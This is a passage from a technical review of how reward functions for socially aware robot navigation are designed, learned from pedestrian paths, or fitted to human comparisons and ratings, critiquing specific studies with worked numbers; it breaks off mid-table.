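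A better objection is that their own remedy could be written as a reward. They want robots to predict which actions a community would judge wrongful and to count those predictions as losses, and such a prediction could be a term in the reward function. Their argument therefore applies to a fixed list written in advance, but not to rewards in general. It also doesn't show that a fixed list is useless. Most deliveries get made even when the contracts have gaps, and a robot with an incomplete reward may likewise be acceptable if the missing cases are rare and do little harm.

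Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw a practical lesson from the economics of incentives. Paying teachers according to test results can lead them to neglect whatever the tests don't measure, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, a designer who can measure speed well but courtesy badly may get better results by weakening the reward for speed. In the SARL reward, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 per second would cut the reward lost by arriving after 12 seconds instead of 10 from 0.066 to 0.018. Even a rough courtesy term could then outweigh that loss.

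### Norms at a price

When a reward is a weighted sum, a robot will accept a penalty if it gains more reward elsewhere. Under the SARL reward, for example, the robot would accept a collision risk of about one in eight to save two seconds.

Even a very large penalty lets the robot trade collision risk for reward. With 1 for arriving and −1,000 for a collision, the robot still gains on average from any attempt that carries less than about a 0.1% risk. *KinematicRL* (2026) first states that the robot must keep a minimum distance from every person at every moment, but then puts this requirement into the reward as a soft penalty, so the robot can break the rule whenever the other rewards outweigh the penalty.

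Robots probably should weigh some norms against other goals. People accept less personal space in a full lift, and pedestrians cross to the wrong side of a corridor when the correct side is blocked. But the designer chooses a norm's weight without knowing how rude it will make the robot.

Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer set the amount instead. The robot receives a reward for its task and a separate cost for breaking a norm, and training looks for the policy with the

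highest expected total reward, subject to: expected total cost ≤ d

where d is a limit that the designer chooses. The usual method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and changes λ after each round of training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (average cost − d))

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty weight λ rises if the robot goes over the limit and falls if it stays under. The method still uses a penalty weight, but the algorithm has to find it.

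An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a policy with a reward of 90 and a cost of 12 to one with a reward of 70 and a cost of 5. With a cost limit of 8, only the second is allowed. A weighted sum would also favor the second policy if the designer happened to choose a fixed penalty weight on cost above about 2.9.

A weakness of the limit is that it applies only to the average. With the same numbers, a robot that used the first policy on three trips out of seven would have an average cost of exactly 8 and an average reward of 78.6. It would satisfy the constraint and score better by being rude on those three trips.

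### A limit on getting too close

*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies such a limit to a robot moving among 20 simulated pedestrians. The robot counts as intruding when it comes within 0.25 metres of someone's body or enters a circle around either of that person's next two predicted positions. These circles grow when recent predictions have been wrong, so the robot gives unpredictable people more room. The limit applies to the total intrusion over a run, counting only the deepest intrusion at each step.

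| Robot | Reached the goal | Collided | Average time | Time spent where someone was about to be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 67.8% | 27.5% | 22.8 s | 1.1% |
| Method of Liu and colleagues | 86.1% | 13.8% | 15.0 s | 6.6% |
| Yao and colleagues, without the limit | 94.1% | 5.9% | 13.4 s | 8.8% |
| Yao and colleagues, with the limit | 96.9% | 2.9% | 17.5 s | 2.7% |

The limit halved the collisions and cut the time the robot spent in people's way by more than two thirds, but made trips about four seconds longer. Among pedestrians who walked in tight groups, which the robot had not met in training, it still reached its goal in 94% of runs. However, the limit only concerns individuals, so a robot could stay within it and still pass between two friends who were far enough apart.

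*Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared limits with weights more directly. Its robot has to follow a leader through a crowd of 39 other people. In the version with an ordinary weighted reward, doubling the weight on other people's safety reduced collisions with people only slightly, from 12.88% to 12.80% of runs. Doubling the weight on staying close to the leader raised those collisions to 15.44% and left the robot's average distance from the leader unchanged.

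Changing the limits had clearer effects. With a strict limit on safety and a loose one on distance, the robot hit people in 8.8% of runs and lost its leader in 10.1%. With the strictness reversed, it hit people in 14.2% and lost its leader in 3.2%. The comparison is slightly biased toward the limits, because the researchers moved two limits in opposite directions but changed only one weight at a time. Still, doubling a weight had strikingly little effect.

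### Who chooses the limit?

A limit is easier to choose than a weight only if the designer understands what it measures. The strictest limit Yao and colleagues test is 0.4. Since the cost is 2.5 times the depth of an intrusion in metres, added up over all the steps of a run, this allows an average of 0.16 metres per run. Pedestrians would hardly regard all the ways of meeting this limit as equivalent. In each run, the robot could go 16 centimetres too deep for one step or one centimetre too deep for 16 steps. It could also intrude by a total of 1.6 metres in one run and not at all in the next nine.

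Raising the limit from 0.4 to 1.2 shortened the average trip from 18.5 to 13 seconds, but it increased the robot's time in people's way from 2.7% to 7.3% and collisions from 2.8% to 6.2% of runs. Yao and colleagues recommend the lowest limit at which training still converges. This is sensible for safety, but it bases the limit on what the algorithm can learn rather than what people mind. In their tests, the average cost also settled close to whatever limit they set.

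Designers can apply a limit at every step instead. One such rule, from *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lets the robot use up at most a fixed share of its remaining safety margin in each step. With a margin of 0.5 and a share of 20%, the margin after the next step must be at least 0.4. Under this rule, several good trips can't make up for a bad one. In a dense crowd, though, somebody may walk up to the robot and use up the margin whatever the robot does, leaving no action that satisfies the rule.

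Only the first two obstacles hold in principle, and both are narrow. A Markov reward can't encode some norms that depend on past events, and a reward for efficiency doesn't determine which side to pass on, but giving the robot a memory and a setting for the local convention removes these barriers in many cases. No one can list every exception in advance, but designers can still write a useful list. The difficulty of weighing intrusion against other goals is practical, because designers can replace weights with limits, though they still need to find out from people how much intrusion is too much.

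## Can the reward be recovered from how people walk?

Pedestrians weigh speed against courtesy when they walk past somebody, so a designer could try to infer the weights from their paths instead of guessing them. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by assuming that recorded behaviour roughly maximises some reward function and then estimating that function. Most of the work on pedestrians builds on *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), which used over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers to estimate how much they disliked each kind of turn and road, expressed as a number of seconds.

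### From paths to weights

The designer first chooses features, which are numbers that describe a path, such as how long it takes or how close it comes to other people. Each feature f has a weight θ, and the weighted sum is the path's cost:

cost(path) = θ₁ · f₁(path) + θ₂ · f₂(path) + …

People do not always take the cheapest path, so the method gives every path a probability that falls exponentially with its cost:

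P(path) = e^(−cost(path)) / Z

Z is the sum of e^(−cost) over all available paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two paths with the same cost are equally likely, and each extra unit of cost divides a path's probability by about 2.7.

Training adjusts the weights until the average of each feature under these probabilities matches its average in the recordings. In each round, every weight changes by

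θ ← θ + η · (model's average − recorded average)

where η sets the size of the step. If the model's walkers split groups more often than real ones do, for example, the cost of splitting a group goes up.

Many other sets of probabilities would match the recorded averages, but the exponential one has the highest entropy, meaning that it favours no path more than the averages require. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) reports that the most popular form of the method by 2022 was a variant called maximum causal entropy. This variant allows for events that the walker could not foresee.

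### The companions and the strangers

Suppose two companions stand some way apart in the path of pedestrians. Walking between them takes 10 seconds and walking round them takes 12. Elsewhere, two strangers stand in the same positions. The designer records 100 pedestrians in each place and describes each path by two features, travel time and whether it splits a group.

| Path | Time | Splits a group | Pedestrians who took it |
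|---|---|---|---|
| Between the companions | 10 s | 1 | 10 |
| Round the companions | 12 s | 0 | 90 |
| Between the strangers | 10 s | 0 | 88 |
| Round the strangers | 12 s | 0 | 12 |

If both weights start at zero, the model predicts that half the pedestrians will go each way. Its prediction that half will split the companions compares with a tenth in the recordings, so the weight on splitting rises. The weight on time hardly changes at first, because people look patient when they detour round the companions and hurried when they cut between the strangers. Once the weight on splitting accounts for the detours, the weight on time rises too.

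Training produces a penalty of about 1 per second of walking and 4.2 for splitting a group, so splitting the companions is as bad as 4.2 seconds of extra walking. A robot that minimises the total penalty goes round the companions, for a total of 12 instead of 14.2, but walks between the strangers.

Without the group feature, no weight on travel time predicts the right behaviour towards both companions and strangers, because the travel times are the same in both places. The best fit is a weight near zero, which predicts that about half the pedestrians will walk through in each place. Features for distance, speed or acceleration would not help, because the two pairs stand in the same positions. The method can estimate the weight of a norm, but an engineer still has to identify the norm and add a feature for it.

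### Which features did researchers choose?

Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009) extended the method from roads to pedestrians in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*. They learned a cost function from features of the surroundings and used it to predict where people would walk, so a robot could balance its travel time against disrupting them.

*Learning to Navigate Through Crowded Environments* (Henry, Vollmer and colleagues, 2010) added features describing how crowded each patch of floor was, and how fast and in which direction people there were moving relative to the robot. Training produced a small penalty for moving with a stream of people and much larger penalties for other directions. In a test scene it had not trained on, with the middle of three streams coming towards it, the robot joined an outer stream going its way. Over six runs, its path was about a third closer to a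 simulated pedestrian's than the shortest path was.

However, the demonstrations came from a crowd simulator whose walkers minimise a cost function that programmers wrote. So the experiment shows that the method can recover a preference for walking with the flow, but not that real pedestrians have one.

In these models, other people are part of the surroundings and do not react to the robot. In *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues (2016) instead gave a probability to each combination of paths for everyone present. Trautman's planner had done the same in the cafeteria, but Kretzschmar's team learned the feature weights from recordings. Some features cover how people walk, such as time, speed, acceleration and distance from others. Other features cover discrete choices, such as which side to pass on. One counts the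 groups that somebody walks through, passing one member on the left and another on the right.

For one dataset, four people walked between newspaper articles for an hour and memorised them, a task meant to distract them from how they were walking. Another dataset came from 12 minutes of recordings at a hotel entrance. Ten volunteers then watched animated paths and judged which were human. They accepted as human 79% of the real recordings, 68% of the paths from the new model and 35% of those from the social force model.

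The volunteers' judgements provide little evidence about groups, though. The model can learn how strongly people avoid splitting a group only if it has information about who belongs together, and the four people sent from article to article were not walking as a social group. Kretzschmar and colleagues report no separate results for the group feature.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Pedestrian–robot Coordination* (Gonon and Billard, 2023) used four features, none of them about groups. One is a smoothed version of the interaction energy of Karamouzas and colleagues, which depends on the time to collision. The robotic wheelchair completed four of five trips along a corridor at EPFL, a university in Lausanne. On the other trip, the supervisor stopped it when it tried to pass between two people who were standing too close together, one of whom had not seen it.

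Gonon and Billard blame errors in sensing and steering, the poor accuracy of the smoothed energy at short range, and the model's assumption that pedestrians will cooperate. These problems explain why the robot left too little clearance, but without a group feature, nothing discouraged it from passing between people who were talking either.

### Learning from pictures of a doorway

A neural network can reduce the need to choose features by hand. In *Learning How Pedestrians Navigate*, Fahad, Chen and Guo (2018) replaced the weighted sum with a network trained on a large public dataset of pedestrian paths. In *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kathuria, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave their network images of the scene as well.

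They studied a narrow doorway with a robot on one side and a person on the other. Human experts provided 15 demonstrations in a photorealistic simulator, covering seven arrangements of starting points and goals. The network is a U-Net, which turns one image into another. Its input is a map of a 6-by-6-metre area, divided into 10-centimetre squares. The map includes an overhead view of the scene, the past paths of the robot and the person, the person's speed and heading, and the robot's goal. The network outputs a reward for each square.

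During training, the program uses the current rewards to plan a ten-step path and compares it with the expert's next ten steps. It then raises the reward of squares the expert visited more often than the planned path did, and lowers the reward of squares the expert visited less often. Because the input includes past positions, the reward can depend on who reached the door first.

Fifteen demonstrations leave much of the floor unvisited, so Kathuria and colleagues added paths from six random starting points near the robot's own. They also marked the places where the expert had waited for at least three seconds, to teach the robot to stop. But the added paths made the rewards uneven, and the robot could get stuck on a square that had a higher reward than its neighbours. The full method, S-MEDIRL, therefore penalises sharp differences in reward between neighbouring squares.

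The tests used 13 new arrangements at the same doorway, with five runs of each. The simulated person never backed off. S-MEDIRL planned a path every 0.2 seconds, and ORCA steered the robot along it. For comparison, the team tested ORCA with an ordinary shortest-path planner, and a version that returned to the start after ten seconds of deadlock, waited for the person to pass and tried again.

Without the back-off rule, ORCA succeeded only in the three arrangements without a deadlock. With the rule, the robot succeeded in about 82% of runs and failed in two arrangements where it started in the person's way. An ordinary version of the learned method also reached only about 82%, because the robot sometimes got stuck. S-MEDIRL reached about 92%, or six or seven more runs out of 65, and avoided deadlocks by making room for the person in advance. When a deadlock threatened, the person took about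 20 seconds longer with the back-off rule than with the learned methods, and the robot took about 30 seconds longer.

This is a good result for 15 demonstrations, but the back-off rule is crude, and a better place to wait might have prevented its failures. All the tests were simulated, with one doorway and one other person. Kathuria and colleagues criticise handcrafted rewards as often ill-defined or biased by design choices, but none of the robots they compared was trained on one. They acknowledge that their method depends on good demonstrations, and that the quality of a demonstration is hard to measure.

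### Many rewards fit the same paths

Recorded behaviour never determines the reward completely. Ziebart and colleagues noted in their work on taxi drivers that a reward of zero everywhere makes every path optimal, including the recorded ones. Matching the feature averages rules out this reward, because with zero weights half the pedestrians would walk between companions, which doesn't match the recordings, but other ambiguities remain.

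If the designer had recorded only the companions, training could have produced a penalty of 1 per second and 4.2 for splitting them, or no penalty for time and 2.2 for splitting them. Either way, 90% of pedestrians go round. But if a wall makes the detour four seconds long instead of two, only 55% go round under the first pair of penalties, compared with 90% under the second.

The standard reply is that a robot does not need the true weights. If people's real reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, a robot that matches their average feature values earns as much of that reward as they do. This holds for the recorded scenes but not for the scene with the wall, so the designer also has to record varied scenes. In the example, recording the strangers settled the question because it showed what people would accept to save two seconds when no group was in the way.

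Without discounting, adding a potential-based shaping term to a cost changes neither how well it fits the recordings nor which paths it favours. No amount of recording can therefore show whether the cost includes such a term, but this ambiguity is harmless.

### Whose habits does the robot learn?

The method allows for variation in how people walk by predicting probabilities over paths instead of a single path, but a robot still has to choose one. Kretzschmar and colleagues had their wheelchair follow the most likely path because sampling from the probabilities was too slow. A single set of weights also averages over everybody. If half the pedestrians are hurrying and half are strolling, the weights may describe someone walking at a moderate pace, which matches neither group.

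Inverse reinforcement learning also treats habits and norms alike, because it learns only from what people do. In the example, the ten pedestrians who walked between the companions lower the estimated penalty for splitting a group, even if the companions glared at all of them. Recording everyone's paths together helps a little, because the data then include who had to swerve or slow down, but they still leave out the glares.

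### Is the method too slow?

The model's averages change whenever the weights do, so training has to recompute which paths are likely each time. This is easy with two routes, but a robot that can pass each of ten people on the left or the right has 1,024 ways through, not counting the ways those people can pass each other. Kretzschmar and colleagues therefore considered only a small number of likely combinations.

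Computing time now seems a weaker objection than it once did. Gonon and Billard avoided searching through all the alternatives by assuming only that each recorded path was better than small variations of it. Training on 22 scenes from a shopping mall took four to seven minutes. Baghi and Dudek (2021), in *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also developed a more efficient algorithm for learning from observed paths. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* (2024) reports accurate predictions in real crowds after training on only a few paths. Planning on a moving robot is still demanding, and the wheelchair at EPFL took account of at most three pedestrians at a time.

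### Should a robot walk like a person?

Even a perfect model of how people walk might be the wrong model for a robot. The evidence is thin and mixed. Henry and colleagues cite research by Kirby and colleagues in which people clearly preferred a robot that accompanied them in a more human-like way. But when the EPFL wheelchair, using weights learned from people, joined a lane of pedestrians, one pedestrian stepped away from it. On another trip, a pedestrian ahead of it also moved farther away. Two incidents prove little, but they are consistent with people wanting more room from a machine than from each other.

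Designers can instead collect demonstrations of how a robot should move. Kretzschmar and colleagues suggest steering the robot by remote control while it learns when human-like walking is unwanted. In *Learning Human-Aware Robot Navigation from Physical Interaction via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Kollmitz, Koller and colleagues built a robot with a force-sensitive shell, which test subjects pushed to show how they wanted it to pass them. Pushes, like the comparisons and ratings that other methods learn from, are better evidence of what people want than recordings of how they walk.

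### Copying the path and skipping the reward

With good demonstrations, a designer can also train the robot to copy them without inferring a reward. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains a network to predict the demonstrator's next move. However, a small error takes the robot somewhere the demonstrator never went, where its next prediction is likely to be worse, and the errors build up. Yildirim and Ugur (2022), in *Learning social navigation from demonstrations with conditional neural processes*, added a detector that switches the robot to an ordinary reactive controller in unfamiliar situations.

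In *Trajectory Learning with Graph Representations for Social Robot Navigation*, Kartal, Kilic and colleagues (July 2026) developed this approach further. They represent the crowd as a graph, with a node for each person and the robot, and links between all the nodes. One network learns to compress the graph into a fixed number of values by reconstructing everyone's position from them. Another uses these values to predict the robot's whole path together with the future state of the crowd. It trains on moments from all along the path, not just the next move, so errors have less chance to build up.

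A human operator recorded 160 demonstrations in a simulated warehouse with four to seven pedestrians, some of whom stood talking. The table compares the full method to behaviour cloning (with and without the graph) and to Diffusion Policy, a much larger imitation model that generates movements by gradually removing noise.

| Method | Reached the goal | Closest distance to a person | Intrusions within 0.45 m per run |
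|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 88.1% | 0.97 m | 0.26 |
| Diffusion Policy | 90.6% | 1.04 m | 0.20 |
| Behaviour cloning with the graph | 97.5% | 1.08 m | 0.15 |
| Full method | 98.1% | 1.17 m | 0.09 |

Nearly all the improvement in success came from the graph. Predicting whole paths mainly helped the robot to keep its distance.

The gap was wider on SCAND, a public dataset of robots that people steered among real pedestrians. Behaviour cloning ended close enough to the operator's final position in 53% of five-second clips, compared with 98% for the full method. The full method's closest distance to a person averaged 1.28 metres, compared with 1.39 for the operators. But the pedestrians followed their recorded paths whatever the robot did, and the clips came only from outdoor places without significant obstacles.

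Kartal and colleagues argue that handcrafted rewards reduce social behaviour to static criteria. But they did not test a robot trained on such a reward, and they judged their own robots partly by Hall's fixed distances. None of their measures shows whether a robot went round the people in conversation or passed between them.

A robot that copies paths has no reward function to inspect with the sanity checks of Knox and colleagues. Its designer cannot calculate how much collision risk the robot would accept to save two seconds. The designer also cannot find out that splitting a group carries the same penalty as 4.2 seconds of walking, then raise that penalty to ten seconds for a hospital.

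An explicit reward function also carries over to new situations. If the robot gets wider or the corridor gets narrower, a planner can replan with the same reward function, whereas a robot that copies paths may need new demonstrations. But this advantage depends on the form of the reward. The network for the doorway produces a separate reward for each of 3,600 squares, and none of its outputs is a penalty that a designer could read or change for cutting in front of someone.

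## Can the reward be learned from comparisons and ratings?

Recordings of pedestrians don't show what annoys them, so a designer can have people watch a robot and ask what they think of it. In preference learning, people see two clips and pick the better one, and a program fits a reward function to their choices. In other methods, people rate a scene or answer questions about it. A rater only has to recognise good behaviour, which is easier than demonstrating it or writing a formula for it.

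### From choices to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and players of Atari video games on people's choices between clips of one or two seconds. To connect choices with rewards, they used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise comparison. Let R₁ be the sum of the predicted rewards over the first clip and R₂ the sum over the second. The model gives the probability that a person prefers the first clip as

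P(1 over 2) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. It is 50% when the totals are equal, 73% with a lead of 1, and 88% with a lead of 2. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with players instead of clips and wins instead of choices.

The reward function is usually a neural network. For each pair of clips, two labels y₁ and y₂ record the person's choice. They are 1 and 0 if the person chose the first clip, 0 and 1 for the second, and 0.5 each for no preference. Training adjusts the network to minimise the sum, over all pairs, of

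−y₁ · log P(1 over 2) − y₂ · log P(2 over 1)

This sum is large when the network gives a low probability to the clips that people chose. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the robot on the fitted reward.

Suppose 100 people compare a clip of a robot passing between two companions with a clip of it going round them, and 90 prefer the detour. The fitted total reward for the detour is then about 2.2 higher, because the preference ratio is 9 to 1 and e^2.2 is about 9. Inverse reinforcement learning gives the same difference if 90 of 100 pedestrians go round and time carries no penalty, since the two formulas are identical when there are only two options. But the people comparing clips are judging a robot rather than choosing their own path, so the fitted reward also reflects any extra consideration they want from a machine beyond what they show each other.

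Engineers don't have to define a feature for splitting a group, because the network can learn one from people's positions and velocities. But it can do so only if the clips include companions, so that raters can object when a robot passes between them.

Christiano and colleagues found that people compare clips more consistently than they score them. They assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, so that occasional mistakes would not distort the reward. Systematic bias is harder to handle. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference learning, warns that the learned reward can misrepresent what people want if their errors follow a pattern that the model leaves out.

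One of the Atari experiments resembles walking with the flow of pedestrians. In the racing game Enduro, the researchers wanted a car to stay level with the other cars instead of overtaking them. After about 1,300 comparisons, and without a handwritten formula for keeping pace, it did so for a substantial part of the time, although changes of scenery disrupted this behavior.

### What human raters taught robots

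In *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, Wang, Wang and Min (2022) applied the method, which they called FAPL, to robots moving among pedestrians. They first had a simulated robot explore, rewarding it for reaching unusual states, and used a keyboard to steer it through 500 demonstrations. Ten students and professionals in robotics then made 1,500 comparisons between clips from the exploration and the demonstrations. The program chose the pairs whose ranking was least certain under its current reward. Each clip lasted about 15 seconds, long enough to show a detour and its result.

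Among 15 simulated pedestrians, the FAPL robot spent 4.8% of its time within 0.3 metres of somebody, compared with 25.1% for SARL, and it arrived about four and a half seconds sooner. A version without the demonstrations and the exploration spent 6.1% of its time that close, so most of the improvement did not depend on them. However, the comparison puts SARL at a disadvantage, because its reward has no penalty beyond 0.2 metres and its robot could see only 90 degrees in this test, whereas the original could see in all directions. FAPL also used a different learning algorithm.

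Ten volunteers then walked among real robots. Those who spent more than two seconds within 0.6 metres of the robot found FAPL clearly more comfortable and natural than SARL. One participant liked that FAPL "went left to detour at the start" instead of heading into the middle of the crowd. Another was annoyed by SARL's sudden stops, but some of these may have been caused by a safety rule that halted the robot whenever it chose a turn of more than 90 degrees.

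A year later, *NaviSTAR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) came closer to isolating the effect of the reward. The team tested two networks, each with a handcrafted reward and with one learned from 5,000 comparisons made by more than ten supervisors. Eight people walked with the resulting robots and rated comfort and naturalness on a scale from 20 to 100. With the older network, from DS-RNN, the average rating was 80 for the handcrafted reward and 89 for the learned one. With the team's new network, the averages were 86 and 93.

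The learned reward therefore added seven to nine points, while the new network added only four to six. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only eight raters and the robots with handcrafted rewards also used a different learning algorithm. But it is better evidence about social norms than most simulations provide, because the raters had shared a space with the robot.

This evidence is about individual encounters, though, because both teams trained their robots among ORCA pedestrians, who walk alone. The supervisors could teach the robot to turn early, move smoothly and keep its distance, but had little chance to teach it about groups.

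### Ratings of whole scenes

Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2023) built SocNavGym, a simulator that does include groups, conversations and people using a laptop. They argue that rewards based only on distance suit collision avoidance better than social navigation, because a robot can disturb two people talking without entering the personal space of either.

Their reward takes its social term from SNGNN-v2, a network trained on people's opinions of scenes with a robot in them. The network gives each scene a score between 1, for no disturbance, and 0, for extreme disturbance. At an ordinary step the robot receives

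β · (distance gained towards the goal) + δ · (score − 1)

where β and δ are weights that the designer chooses. The score depends on who is interacting with whom, as well as on distance and movement. This reward can therefore treat two people in conversation differently from two strangers who stand equally far apart.

Kapoor and colleagues trained the same learning algorithm on this reward and on a conventional one with a distance penalty, and tested each robot in 100 runs per setting.

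| Setting | Social term | Hit a person | Hit anything | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person and a plant | Distance | 2% | 9% | 10% |
| One person and a plant | Ratings | 2% | 6% | 26% |
| Seven people, mostly in groups | Distance | 0% | 2% | 50% |
| Seven people, mostly in groups | Ratings | 6% | 12% | 8% |
| The same, with groups that form and dissolve | Distance | 1% | 13% | 53% |
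| The same, with groups that form and dissolve | Ratings | 1% | 1% | 4% |

The learned term did far better in the last setting but led to more collisions in the second. A stalled robot rarely hits anyone, and the robot with the distance penalty ran out of time in half its runs in the second setting.

The robot trained on the ratings caused much less discomfort in all three settings, as measured by SNGNN-v2. This was expected, because training had targeted that measure. The measure also seems to add up over a run, which favours a robot that arrives quickly. The experiment shows that a robot can learn from a reward fitted to ratings, but the team did not ask people whether they preferred the resulting behaviour.

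### Five questions about a picture

In *HALO* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2025), annotators view footage from a robot's camera, recorded while a human operator steered the robot. They answer five yes-or-no questions about whether the robot can turn left, turn right, slow down or speed up, and whether it is in danger or behaving badly. They can skip ahead as long as the answers stay the same. The team annotated 25 scenes from SCAND, about 107,000 frames, and added 116 scenes of its own. Because SCAND consists almost entirely of successful runs, about 100 of the added scenes were short runs that would have ended in a collision or another unsafe outcome.

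The program turns the answers into a ranking of possible actions. The operator's action ranks first, and the others rank roughly by how close they are to it, with a strong bias towards any direction the annotator favoured. If the annotator reports danger, a slower movement with a sharper turn replaces the operator's action at the top.

To fit a reward to a ranking, HALO uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry beyond pairs. If three actions have rewards a, b and c, the probability of ranking them in that order is

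[e^a / (e^a + e^b + e^c)] · [e^b / (e^b + e^c)]

The first factor is the probability that the first action is preferred to the other two, and the second is the probability that the second action is preferred to the third. A single ranking replaces comparisons between every pair.

The researchers tested the reward on a real wheeled robot, with ten trials in each of three places. For comparison, they handcrafted a reward based on smoothness and the distances to the goal and obstacles. IQL is an algorithm that learns from recorded data, and DWA is a classical planner.

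| Robot | Outdoor crossing | Pavement in low light | Hallway with glass walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| DWA | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| IQL with the handwritten reward | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| IQL with HALO's reward | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| DWA with HALO's reward | 70% | 70% | 40% |

Robots trained with IQL succeeded in 25 of 30 trials using HALO's reward and in 6 using the handwritten reward. Part of that gap comes from the sensors, because the handwritten reward uses lidar to measure obstacles, which does not detect glass, while HALO learns from camera images. The classical planner matched or beat HALO everywhere except in the glass hallway. HALO's robot also did not keep track of obstacles that had left its view, and it sometimes avoided one only to turn back into it.

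HALO's reward led to different behavior around pedestrians depending on the method that used it. On the dark pavement, the planner using this reward kept well away from pedestrians, while the policies trained on it often passed closer to them.

HALO's questions cover what the robot can safely do, but not whether anyone minds. Any norms in the reward come mostly from the operators, who presumably steered around groups, and from the annotators' sense of which directions were acceptable. The method is closer to imitation than its description as preference learning suggests.

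### Replacing the raters with a rule

Chen and colleagues, who argue against handcrafted rewards in the introduction to their SPLC paper, use a program instead of human raters to write the labels. They call this a social preference feedback mechanism and say it quantifies broad social norms.

The method starts from a stored record of about 500,000 steps of simulated navigation, in which 76.2% of runs reached the goal and 23.6% ended in a collision. The program draws 2,000 random pairs of segments, each 15 steps long. It then divides a total of 1 between the two segments of each pair:

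- If only one of them contains a collision, the other gets 0.9.
- Otherwise, the one that came closer to its goal gets 0.7, with an adjustment for risk.
- If both made the same progress, each gets 0.5, with the same adjustment.

The adjustment is

α = 0.1 · tanh((μ₀ − μ₁) / (μ_max − μ_min))

where μ₀ and μ₁ measure how often the robot was dangerously close to a pedestrian in each segment, and μ_max and μ_min are the extremes in the data. The program subtracts α from the first segment's label and adds it to the second's, so the riskier segment loses a little.

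SPLC fits its reward to these labels with a network from Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*. An ordinary reward network looks at one step at a time and counts all steps equally. The preference transformer lets the reward r at each step depend on everything earlier in the clip, and gives each step a weight w:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Kim and colleagues argue that people judge events in light of what came before and pay most attention to striking moments. They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in mazes, using human labels. The robot's average score was 49 with the preference transformer, 20 with an ordinary reward network, and 59 with the benchmark's own reward. The transformer's weights peaked at moments such as a crucial turn or a fall onto the robot's back.

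A reward with this kind of memory could represent who gave way first at a doorway, but very little in SPLC's labels requires memory. Progress depends only on where a segment starts and ends, and risk is a count of dangerous steps, so a reward computed one step at a time could represent nearly everything in the labels.

Kim and colleagues also compared their human labels with labels from a script, and the two often differed. The script did not account for context obvious to a person, such as which way the robot was heading. Kim and colleagues concluded that tests with scripted labels can be misleading.

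### Do the labels contain any norms?

A handcrafted reward is usually built from collisions, progress and closeness to people. Chen and colleagues also chose the order of priority among these, the values 0.9 and 0.7, and the size of the risk adjustment. They therefore still specify behaviour by hand, but in the labels rather than the reward.

None of the rules cover groups, lanes or passing sides. A robot's label does not change if it passes between two companions without coming dangerously close to either. The network could learn a norm by accident if following it happened to coincide with faster progress, but the same is true of any reward for arriving early.

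The simulated crowd offers few examples because its six ORCA pedestrians form no groups and no lasting flow. Chen and colleagues write that their robot can anticipate the crowd's collective flow, but its training and tests included little flow.

The risk adjustment is also too small to change which segment is preferred. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, α is never larger than about 0.08, and a label of 0.7 cannot fall below 0.62. A segment that gains 3 metres with the robot dangerously close to somebody at every step still gets a higher label than one that gains 2.9 metres with no dangerous steps. Over many pairs, the network can learn that risk slightly lowers a segment's value, but whenever two segments are alike on collisions, the rule gives the higher label to the one with more progress.

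The rule ignores the size of the lead in progress, so a lead of one centimetre gets the same 0.7 label as a lead of 3 metres. No reward function can fit such labels exactly, because the Bradley-Terry model adds up differences in reward. If segment A beats B with probability 0.7, and B beats C with probability 0.7, the model implies that A beats C with probability 0.84, but the label for that pair is also 0.7 before any adjustment.

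The learned reward also weakens the priority of safety. The labels always rank a segment without a collision above one with a collision, but the fitted reward gives the safer segment only a finite advantage, about 2.2 for a label of 0.9, compared with 0.85 for a label of 0.7. A robot trained on this reward can still accept some collision risk to make progress, as it could under a weighted sum.

Short segments are also a problem because they can end before a detour helps. With quarter-second steps, which are common in these simulators, a 15-step segment lasts just under four seconds. A robot that moves away from a crowded spot for two seconds and then heads for its goal has made no progress by the end of the segment. One that pushes 3 metres into the crowd gets the better label, even if people block its way a second later. The FAPL participant praised the kind of early detour that this rule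 can mark down, and FAPL's raters had 15 seconds to see its benefit.

This does not prove that SPLC makes robots short-sighted, because the policy maximises reward over the whole run, so later steps can make up for a retreat, much as they do with a progress reward. But Chen and colleagues write that relying too heavily on the distance to the goal may cause short-sighted behaviour, and their second rule measures that same distance.

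### Why did SPLC do better?

Chen and colleagues compared SPLC with three other rewards: a handcrafted one, one fitted to human labels as in NaviSTAR, and one from a method designed to tolerate wrong labels. They used three algorithms for offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on stored data without further trials. The main risk of this approach is overestimating the value of actions missing from the data. IQL avoids evaluating such actions, CQL lowers their estimated value, and TD3BC keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. They tested each robot in 500 simulated crossings.

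| Algorithm | Reward | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Handcrafted | 93.4% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 11.95 s |
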